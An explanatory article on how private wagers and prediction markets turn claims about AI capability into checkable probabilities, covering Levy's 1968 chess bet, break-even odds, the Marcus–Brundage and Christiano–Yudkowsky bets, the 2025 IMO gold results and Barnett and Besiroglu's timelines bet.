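# Bets and prediction markets as tests of claims about AI capability

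## How a bet or a prediction market states a probability

People who disagree about what AI will be able to do, and by when, sometimes bet on it. Two named people may agree on a private wager, or many strangers may trade on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Either way, an observer can work out a probability from the terms on which people will risk their money, which is hard to do with a remark such as "computers will soon play master chess". A well-known early example is the wager about computer chess that David Levy, then the Scottish champion, made in 1968.

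### Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 Levy attended a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there he played a friendly game of chess against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the leading figures in artificial intelligence, and won. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy recalled thinking this was nonsense (*Oral History of David Levy*, Computer History Museum, 2006), as he had easily beaten one of the programs of the day a few weeks earlier. He offered to bet £500, when he was earning £895 a year. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department and was hosting the party, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives the value of £500 at that time as $1,250.

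The bet then grew to £1,250, though nobody ever wrote the terms down. The AI researcher Seymour Papert joined for £250 after proposing a five-year deadline, which Levy turned down as unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, with a side bet that the program to beat Levy would be one he had helped develop.

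The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, a few days before the deadline. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a mainframe in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records a draw, two wins for Levy, a loss and another win. That gave him the match 3½–1½, so the players skipped the sixth game. In the first game, Levy misjudged a piece sacrifice, and the program reached an endgame three pawns up but failed to win it. In the next two, he made quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search, and waited for it to weaken its own position. He then needed only half a point to tie the match and keep his money, so he tried sharp tactical play in the fourth game, and lost. He returned to the slow strategy for the fifth.

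After ten years, no program had beaten Levy in a match, which settled the bet but was much weaker evidence of how far off such a program was. In *The Spectator* that November, Levy (1978) admitted that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible in 1968, and thought a program might be world champion "within a decade or two". The outcome also depended on an unwritten detail, whether a loss meant a single game or a whole match. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) had described the wager as going a decade without losing to a computer, and on that reading Levy might have lost the bet by losing the fourth game.

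McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter. He wrote that he did not mind losing because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, whereas the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that examine enormous numbers of positions. Michie and Papert also paid, but according to Levy, Kozdrowicki never did.

Levy won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting because he could see the programs improving. At a conference that year, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Levy himself had lost 4–0, the score he had predicted, to the program Deep Thought in 1989. McCarthy's forecast was therefore about eleven years too early, but the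 result of the ten-year bet showed only that it was wrong.

### Odds, stakes and the break-even probability

A bettor's stake is the sum he or she loses by being wrong, and the odds are the ratio between the two sides' stakes. Levy had bet at even money, with equal stakes on both sides. A year before the deadline, when he already expected to win, he told Sports Illustrated, "I'd need odds the next time," meaning that his opponent would have to risk more than he did.

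How much more depends on how likely each side thinks the event is, and the link between the two is expected value: the average payoff of a bet, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose someone risks a stake S to win a sum W, and gives the winning outcome a probability p. Then

expected value = p × W − (1 − p) × S

The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which a bet's expected gain is zero. It equals S / (S + W), where S is the amount risked and W is the amount that could be won. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 therefore breaks even at 300/400, or 75%. If she believes her chance of winning is 80%, she should expect to gain 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300, or $20, on average. If she believes it is 70%, she should expect to lose $20.

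Her counterparty, the person on the other side of the bet, risks $100 to win $300 and breaks even if the event has a 25% chance of not happening, which means a 75% chance of happening. If she thinks the event is 85% likely and the counterparty thinks it is 60% likely, both can expect to profit by their own estimates. They cannot both be right about the probability, but the bet requires only that one estimate be above 75% and the other below it.

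At even money, the break-even probability is 50%. Assuming both men were betting for the money, onlookers could therefore infer from Levy's wager with McCarthy only that Levy thought a winning program less likely than not and that McCarthy thought the reverse. Levy says he was certain, and he could have shown more of that certainty by offering McCarthy better odds. Staking £500 against McCarthy's £100 would have put Levy's break-even probability at 83%. The formula also leaves out what the stake could have earned elsewhere during those ten years, which matters a good deal for long bets.

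### From a wager to a contract with a price

The two parties to a private bet have to find each other and agree on the odds. The economist Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, uses a bet on rain to show how strangers can trade the same agreement. John and Mary each give $5 to Frank, whom both trust. In effect, John holds a note worth $10 if it rains on Monday, and Mary holds one worth $10 if it stays dry. A bank can take Frank's place by selling anyone the pair of notes for $10. The bank runs no risk, since exactly one note of each pair will pay. Mary can buy a pair, keep the "dry" note and sell the "rain" note to the highest bidder. If "rain" notes sell for $3.20, Hanson reads the price as a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32%.

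On Kalshi, an exchange where people trade such contracts for real money, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "no" contract does the reverse. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* gives the example of two people who both think "yes" has a 60% chance. They would price "yes" at 60 cents and "no" at 40 cents, and together they pay in the dollar that one of them will collect. By the same break-even formula, a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance, because the buyer of "yes" risks 60 cents to win 40, and 60/(60 + 40) is 60%. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely would want to buy "yes" at 60 cents, since the contract is worth 70 cents to them on average. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely would rather buy "no" at 40 cents.

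The exchange matches traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which they are waiting to buy or sell. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for "yes" is 71 cents and the lowest offer is 74 cents. An offer to buy "yes" at 71 is also an offer to sell "no" at 29. A trade happens when someone accepts a waiting price, and the price moves once traders have used up the orders there. Buying both sides at once would cost 74 + 29 = 103 cents for a guaranteed dollar, and Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* calls the extra 3 cents the spread. The market's probability is therefore a range, here 71% to 74%, which can be much wider where few people trade. Some markets pay an automatic trader to keep quoting prices. Prices can also be biased. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found in 41.6 million trades that Kalshi's customers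 bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no".

### Four settings, and what people can lose in them

Public claims about AI appear in four settings: private wagers; real-money exchanges, such as Kalshi and Polymarket; play-money markets, such as Manifold, where people trade similar contracts in the site's own currency; and forecasting platforms, such as Metaculus, which collect and score probability forecasts without trading. In each setting, someone must eventually decide, under stated criteria, whether the event happened. This decision is called the resolution.

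| Setting | Who is on the other side | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Where the probability appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private wager | One named person | The other person's stake | One's own stake | In the odds, as a limit on each side's belief |
| Real-money exchange | Usually a stranger | 40 cents on a "yes" contract bought at 60, before fees | 60 cents | In the price |
| Play-money market | Another user | Play money and standing on the site | Play money and standing | In the price |
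| Forecasting platform | Nobody | A better score | A worse score | In the forecast itself |

A private bet can affect more than the bettors' money. Levy told the Computer History Museum that the publicity had been very good for his career. He also ran the risk, which the table leaves out, that a loser would not pay. An exchange deals with this risk by collecting the full dollar in advance. It also lets traders sell their contracts at the current price before resolution, whereas Levy's opponents could not sell their side of the bet after shaking hands.

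On a forecasting platform, a person can put an event at 3% without having to find anyone who disagrees, so the platform can gather forecasts on questions that would attract no bets. The forecaster risks their reputation.

### Why stakes might help: Hanson's proposal

The two classic arguments for attaching stakes to claims are that stakes make careless or insincere claims expensive and that they pay people to reveal what they know. Hanson applied both to scientific disputes. He complained that academics earn publications, grants and tenure for telling a story that other insiders like, and gain little if they later turn out to be right. He proposed markets in "idea futures", in which an author words a claim, a judging organisation agrees to rule on it later, and anyone may trade on the answer in the meantime. Newspapers would print the going odds as the current state of expert opinion, and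 scientists would be expected to back their claims with at least a token sum.

Hanson quotes a precedent for the idea from about 1651. A medical outsider challenged the established physicians to divide several hundred patients with him by lot, count the funerals on each side, and bet 300 florins on the result.

He illustrates the first argument with Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when his peers still called it impossible. In a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1 to 4, which amounts to claiming at least a 20% chance that he would be proved right. Critics who ridiculed the theory would then have had to let that figure stand or put up money to lower it.

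Hanson's second argument uses a hypothetical example in which a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino and subsidises a market on it. The market price implies a 5% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value, and a laboratory spends about $300,000 over three years measuring it. By the time the laboratory has a result, the market's estimate has fallen to 4%, but the result puts the chance at 0.1% at most. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes, argues its case, and sells as the price falls to 0.7%, gaining $400,000. The foundation never had to choose a researcher or a method. But the laboratory keeps its result secret until it has finished buying, and Hanson concedes that a trader who cannot yet tell what a finding implies may keep it secret for longer.

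These stories describe markets that did not exist. The paper's one real case is Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, who had been betting since 1988 against a bookmaker whose odds came from Britain's official forecasters. Over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. The odds of doing so by luck were between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were, a range so wide that the record is hard to judge. The official forecasters kept ignoring him and declined even token bets. Because a winning record does not compel anyone to listen, Hanson wanted both a market and a norm of asking people who dispute the odds how much they have bet.

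Much of the paper deals with objections, and several apply to claims about AI as much as to claims about physics. Some questions never get a clear answer, so Hanson would let judges return a verdict of "too vague". Other questions take decades to settle. He points out that people in their fifties buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time, though he grants that the extra return for being right may be too small to reward a long wait. Money could also tempt someone to interfere with the event itself, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. He thought this risk was small for facts of nature, because nobody can change them. The risk is presumably greater for a claim about what a company will build by a certain date, since the company's staff can affect the answer.

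A test on real scientific claims came some 25 years later. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) reports that economists at the Stockholm School of Economics set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. The idea came from a conversation in a bar, where Anna Dreber doubted a well-publicized study and her friend Thomas Pfeiffer mentioned Hanson's paper. Replications suit a market unusually well because other researchers will repeat the experiment anyway and traders don't have to wait decades for the answer.

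## What an accepted bet reveals and what its outcome proves

Any accepted bet, such as Levy's with McCarthy, sets only a limit on what each side believes. This can leave a lot unknown about their beliefs, as in the bet Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made on 30 December 2024.

### What the odds reveal about Marcus and Brundage

Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expects AI to advance quickly. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. Four might be expected of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The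 other four are at the limit of what the best humans can do: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If AI can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

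Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. If he took the bet for its payoff, he must think success is at least that likely. Marcus breaks even if AI has a 9% chance of falling short, so by accepting he shows only that he puts success below 91%. Someone who gave AI an 85% chance of managing eight tasks should have been glad to take his side, and so should someone who thought it impossible.

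Marcus and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the 10 to 1 odds. They explained that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Without the note, a reader might have taken the odds as an admission that Marcus expected to lose, because long odds in horse racing go with a horse considered unlikely to win.

Marcus may well have thought Brundage's chance of winning was far below 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. If he agreed with them, his expected gain was 0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000, or $16,260. He could have staked $4.80 against each of Brundage's dollars, instead of 10 cents, and still expected to come out slightly ahead.

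These forecasters were more optimistic about some tasks. On related questions with a later deadline of 2030, they gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. But even if AI did all six of the easier tasks, it would still need to do two of the hardest four to meet the bet's threshold. One reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, because the book, screenplay and discovery tasks demand more than the reader would expect even of human-level AI.

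The charity arrangement makes the odds even harder to interpret. Brundage promised to donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities for the combined $22,000.

Suppose both men would have given these sums to charity anyway. If Brundage wins, he gains control of Marcus's $2,000, and if he loses, he gives up control of his own $20,000. If he thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, winning is worth $1,000 to him and losing costs him $10,000. The ratio is still 1 to 10, so the threshold is still 91%, but the stakes are smaller. If both men would pick the same charity, the result redirects no money at all. And if Brundage would otherwise have kept his $20,000, he is certain to lose it, and the payoff cannot explain why he made the bet. The two men said the bet was meant to contribute to public discussion. They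 are mostly risking their reputations, so the 91% is closer to a public statement of confidence than to a belief revealed by willingness to risk money.

### Scoring an outcome in bits

To work out how much more to trust the winner of a bet, you need the probabilities each bettor gave, and few bettors publish them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did. They are AI safety researchers who had long disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In late 2021 they argued over when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants face six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

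Christiano (2022) reports the final probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI that existed before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

The credit one forecaster earns over another depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first gave to what happened divided by the probability the second gave it. By Bayes' rule, an observer who wonders which of the two has the better picture of the world should multiply the odds favoring the first by this ratio. Credit in bits is the ratio's base-2 logarithm, so each bit doubles the odds, and the bits from separate bets add up.

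| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 in Christiano's favour | 0.13 bit |

An observer who had trusted both men equally would become 67% confident in Yudkowsky after a gold medal, but only 52% confident in Christiano without one. This difference is fair because Christiano expected to be right most of the time and to gain a little from it, at the risk of a larger loss.

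Austin Chen, a founder of the play-money site Manifold, checked the idea with an example in which Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with 1,000 units of play money and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If Yudkowsky wins, he ends with 1,333 units to Christiano's 667, a ratio of about 2 to 1. If Christiano wins, he ends with 1,037 to Yudkowsky's 963, or about 1.08 to 1.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of 2 in credit if an AI did win gold. He therefore invited Yudkowsky to publish a higher probability in advance, which would also have earned Christiano more credit if no AI won. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as a flat 16%.

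The score compares only these two forecasters. Yudkowsky gave 84% to the outcome that did not happen, and a commenter who posted 30% on the same page outscored him by almost as much as he outscored Christiano. Christiano believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, which made him uneasy about the bet because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

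He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views on larger questions. His probability of transformative AI (AI that would cause explosive economic growth or an existential catastrophe) by 2040 would go from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden increase in AI's power, would go from 30% to perhaps 50%. He left out how much his probabilities should fall if no medal came. A consistent forecaster's current probability is the average of the probabilities he would hold after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% to 23.7%.

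Marcus and Brundage cannot be scored this way, because their stakes only set limits on their probabilities. Suppose Brundage's probability is exactly 91%. If Marcus's is 17%, like that of the Metaculus forecasters, eight completed tasks would multiply the odds in Brundage's favour by 5.3, and fewer than eight would multiply them in Marcus's favour by 9.1. If Marcus's is privately 90%, the same sums would go to charity, but the factors would be only 1.01 and 1.1, and observers would learn almost nothing from the result about which man to trust.

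### The 2025 medals and the market on them

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each model scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs, while official IMO graders marked those from Google's model. OpenAI cautioned in its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that this was a research model and that the company would not release anything as capable for several months.

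A commenter on Christiano's post at first thought that the OpenAI result did not yet meet the bet's standards, though it seemed "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. Another commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome and that Chen's Manifold market on the question had resolved "yes", so Yudkowsky earned his one bit.

Christiano's second forecast did better. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he usually defined as problem 6. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. A pair of Google DeepMind systems solved it in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest in any year when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems failed problem 3. Christiano got no credit for this forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it.

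The market's price changed far more than either man's forecast:

| Date | Price of "yes" | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet the price down |
| July 2024 | 69% | DeepMind's systems solved four problems, a silver-medal score |
| January 2025 | 85% | OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model |
| February 2025 | About 91% | DeepMind published strong results on geometry problems |
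| 12 July 2025 | 45% | The contest was days away |
| Late July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced its result |

In *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), a discussion of the DeepMind result, one commenter had bet $500 at even odds in early 2023 that an AI would win gold by 2026, and now thought he would very likely win. According to the comments, the DeepMind result did not already settle the matter because people had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days.

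Some of the movement in the price came from uncertainty about the two men rather than about AI. The market would resolve "yes" if either of them acknowledged success, but their forecasts differed slightly. Christiano's concerned an AI that existed before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". One trader on Manifold repeatedly wanted to bet but decided against it each time. He expected every new model by December to have been trained on the published solutions, and he could not predict whether two people he knew little about would call such a test fair.

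Christiano narrowed the terms in two steps. In January 2025 he told traders on Manifold that he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone. Later, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he listed his conditions, which included a credible public announcement, full solutions with no partial credit, and no adjustments to the system after seeing the problems. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if the question had been whether an AI could solve the 2025 problems before the end of the year. With that wording, Yudkowsky's credit for a gold medal would have been about 0.7 bit.

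Other contracts on the same medals had different terms and prices. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which required a report within a month of the contest, stood at 38% on 9 July 2025. The price of "no" reached 99.9 cents in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money contract, presumably because its outcome depended on two prize organisations with stricter requirements.

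The label "N/A, resolved Dec 9" on several stored copies of Chen's market belongs to a second market that shared the page, so it doesn't contradict the "yes". According to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, the site also let people trade in "Sweepcash" from September 2024 until 28 March 2025, and they could exchange their Sweepcash winnings for dollars. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that a question staff selected for Sweepcash had two markets under one description, with separate trades. The question's creator resolved the play-money market, and staff resolved the Sweepcash one.

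Trading in the Sweepcash version of the IMO question stopped in the autumn of 2024, before the market resolved N/A on 9 December. A trader on Manifold asked why trading had stopped and was told that the resolution criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes market and that the site had "sweepified" the question in haste. Under the rules in Manifold's *Market details*, N/A cancels every trade and reverses any profits, so the resolution refunded traders and did not settle the question about AI. The play-money market continued, and one of the copies labelled N/A also includes a preview of the play-money market trading at 82%.

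### How much one result can show

Christiano doubted the value of the bet before anyone knew the result. He called it mostly a "brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of automated theorem proving, so a medal would be weak evidence about their different theories of intelligence. The bet would not test his habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also would not test his view that progress is smooth in crowded and economically important fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value.

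Another objection concerns how much credit the winner should get. Christiano had first written that an observer who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal. A commenter found this far too strong, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that his version was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. He replied that the factor of 2 is correct for comparing the two forecasts, but that each man had put a few hours' thought into his forecast, and observers want to compare the theories behind them. Observers also have other evidence about the two men, some of which may overlap with the bet.

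Christiano's later account of his own forecast supports the commenter. On Manifold, shortly before the 2025 contest, he recalled that his snap judgement had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. Within a week he raised his estimate, having seen no progress in AI but having looked at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that a wish to stay consistent had kept his final number too low. Yudkowsky had also picked the claim he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be one of Christiano's mistakes. To some extent, then, the bet measured how well Christiano remembered olympiad problems. But he did not think this explained everything, and said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

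A medal is also a noisy measure of ability, because the problems change every year. A former juror of a similar contest pointed out in 2022 that five of the six problems in 2015 were of types that suit a dedicated program, which might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano had similar worries, and his 8% mostly reflected the chance that a conventional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low threshold. The winners were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, but a score based only on "gold" or "no gold" doesn't distinguish them from a conventional theorem prover.

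*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes a similar argument about the exam the models took. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a rating that only two other problems had received since 2000. An IMO normally has two hard problems, both usually easier than that. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and one of the DeepMind systems had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore had no problem at the level where a new ability would have shown. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had warned that even a gold medal for DeepMind's specialised system might reveal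 nothing.

The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. All five proofs were free of logical gaps, even though the models had one submission per problem and software cannot automatically check a proof in ordinary language.

Epoch AI's argument is convincing about how much people learned in July 2025 beyond what they knew in June. It is a much weaker defence of a forecast made in early 2022, before any of the earlier results existed. Most of the evidence against Christiano's 8% estimate came before the bet ended, especially from the silver-medal score in 2024. The settlement therefore gave people who had already changed their minds less reason to do so again, and those who had waited for it were about a year late.

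### Why the two men found so little to bet on

Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, which would have offset much of this noise. The two men looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days".

Yudkowsky answered that he had offered several. He thought Christiano's theory made it more likely that ordinary programmers would earn $10 million a year, that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended, or that someone would spend $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect programmers to earn that much, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the dangers of powerful AI. He was willing to bet on growth, and gave at least a 25% chance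 that it would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the end of the world was clearly near.

The two theories differ most about the last stretch before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and they allow many of the same events in the years before that. Christiano also guessed that Yudkowsky spread his probabilities more widely, and a forecaster who does that will rarely call anything in the near future very unlikely. Christiano did not expect a single observation to refute either theory. He wrote that worldviews usually get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified. When the IMO market neared its end in 2025, one commenter admitted to having lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

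Each question with forecasts like 8% and 16% provides little evidence for either forecaster. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bit, for an average gain of 0.05 bit. If Christiano's 8% was right, his average gain was 0.04 bit. Moving an impartial observer from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, or roughly a hundred such questions. With forecasts of one third and two thirds, the winner gains 1 bit whatever happens, and the forecaster with the right probability gains a third of a bit on average, so thirteen questions would be enough. This is presumably why Christiano preferred to look for disagreements about events of higher probability.

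The bits add up in this way only if the results are independent. Ten bets on ten mathematics contests would provide little more evidence than one, because a single advance in training could decide them all the same way. A useful set of bets would cover subjects on which the theories differ for different reasons, such as economic growth, investment in AI and the pace of progress on several unrelated skills.

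Marcus and Brundage's bet covers ten fairly varied tasks but produces only one result. If AI manages seven of the tasks, Brundage loses just as he would if it managed none, although seven would be much better evidence for his view of AI progress. If each man had published a probability for every task, observers could have scored their forecasts on all ten.

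## Turning a claim about AI into terms that can be judged

Before Marcus and Brundage could bet on their general disagreement about AI progress, they had to turn it into a list of ten tasks, the number of those tasks AI had to complete, and a deadline. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won 24 public bets in a row by early 2023, contrasts the literal wording of a bet with the "vague poetry" people usually use to describe such disagreements.

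To turn a claim about AI into a bet, the bettors choose something observable to stand in for the claim, often called a proxy, and set the level it must reach and the deadline. They also agree on what evidence counts, such as a published test score, and on who decides if the evidence is unclear. They settle the bet at the deadline, or earlier if one side concedes. A mistake at any of these steps can leave them betting on something other than what they disagree about.

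### Seven conditions for short timelines

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability" and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought this estimate was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and "timelines" are forecasts of when it will arrive.

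They listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one would happen by a given deadline. They offered even money for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they wanted 3:1 odds in their favour, so an opponent would risk three dollars for each of theirs.

| Condition | Evidence required | Barnett's later view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | A public document with the scores | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
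| One training run using over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of computing | An estimate at the lowest price of three cloud companies | The trend would easily pass this within 3.5 years |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | A public document with the average score | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | The AI's first program must pass every test case | Wrong programs could pass the test cases |
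| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano's criteria from his bet with Yudkowsky | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | A video or report showing under 1% errors and at most 120% of human time | Probably still a sound bet |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving cars | Tesla's own statistics, including mistakes a human prevented | Most human drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

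The terms also covered several likely disputes. They excluded any result from a model that had trained on the test questions. If the bettors disagreed about a robot, they would email the report's first author to ask whether it met the conditions. But the offer named no judge for the bet as a whole, and Nathan Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 bet and staked $1,500 against $500, had to ask for one. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500.

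Another reader was willing to bet on 2030 if a deliberate slowdown by the major laboratories would cancel the bet. Someone then pointed out that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before release. They asked whether that counted as a slowdown, and the reader was not sure. The clause would have protected him from losing because of a slowdown, but the bettors could have disagreed about which delays counted.

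A list of seven hard tasks can be easier to satisfy than it looks when only two have to be completed. If each task had an independent 30% chance of being completed, at least two would be completed 67% of the time. The real chances were not independent, since one advance in language models could complete several tasks at once.

### Whether the offer contradicted the claim

Some readers objected that the people the offer was aimed at had no reason to accept it. Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet breaks even at a 75% chance of winning (1,500/2,000), but the LessWrong post had put that chance at a little over 30%. One commenter said he roughly agreed with the post but still would not take the bet, and saw no contradiction.

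Barnett replied that the two percentages were about different events. He argued that the seven conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give a much higher chance to two of them being met. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still struggled with driving, dishes and word problems. He also pointed to the even-money bet on 2026.

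Suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that it would bring at least two of the conditions with it. In the remaining 70% of cases, the conditions might still happen, with some probability x. To reach the break-even probability, 30% + 70% × x must equal 75%, so x must be about 64%. The believer therefore has to think that two conditions are likely even if the alarming forecast is wrong. That view is reasonable, and events have supported it, but the original post did not commit anyone to it.

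The even-money bet does not fully support Barnett's reply. Taking it makes sense only if the probability of meeting the conditions by January 2026 is above 50%, and a window of three to seven years from April 2022 had only just opened by then. The poster also imagined an AI that would miss some of the conditions. It could become dangerous through extremely capable software engineering while its understanding of video and the physical world stayed close to the 2022 level. He expected such a system to pass MMLU and APPS, and thought the two mathematics conditions plausible. He still said he would take the 2026 bet.

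Other readers thought the offer gave away too much. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to make the 2030 bet worthwhile, and Barnett said he expected to lose it. He still denied believing in short timelines, because he saw a huge gap between high test scores and large economic effects. He and his opponents may have disagreed less about whether the seven conditions would be met than about what would follow if they were, and the bet could not settle that.

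### Conceding before the deadline

In mid-2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software to solve. He also learned that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the record was low mainly because nobody had tried a larger one. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which meant he expected only to break even on each.

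One reader offered to replace MATH with a problem set closer to what Barnett had thought it was. Barnett declined, partly because he didn't know of another good problem set. He said that he had been careless at the start, and that writing a good bet on timelines was "really, really hard".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and people began telling Barnett that he had lost his bet. The model averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the condition required more than 80% in every subject, and he doubted that GPT-4 had met it. Another commenter pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the terms concerned the cost of training one model, regardless of the cost of the machine. He added that he was thinking of paying early because he did not want to face years of people declaring victory.

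Barnett conceded on 16 March, almost three years before the first deadline. He had concluded that he would very probably lose, and that any win would be on an uninteresting technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to return it if AI progress unexpectedly stalled.

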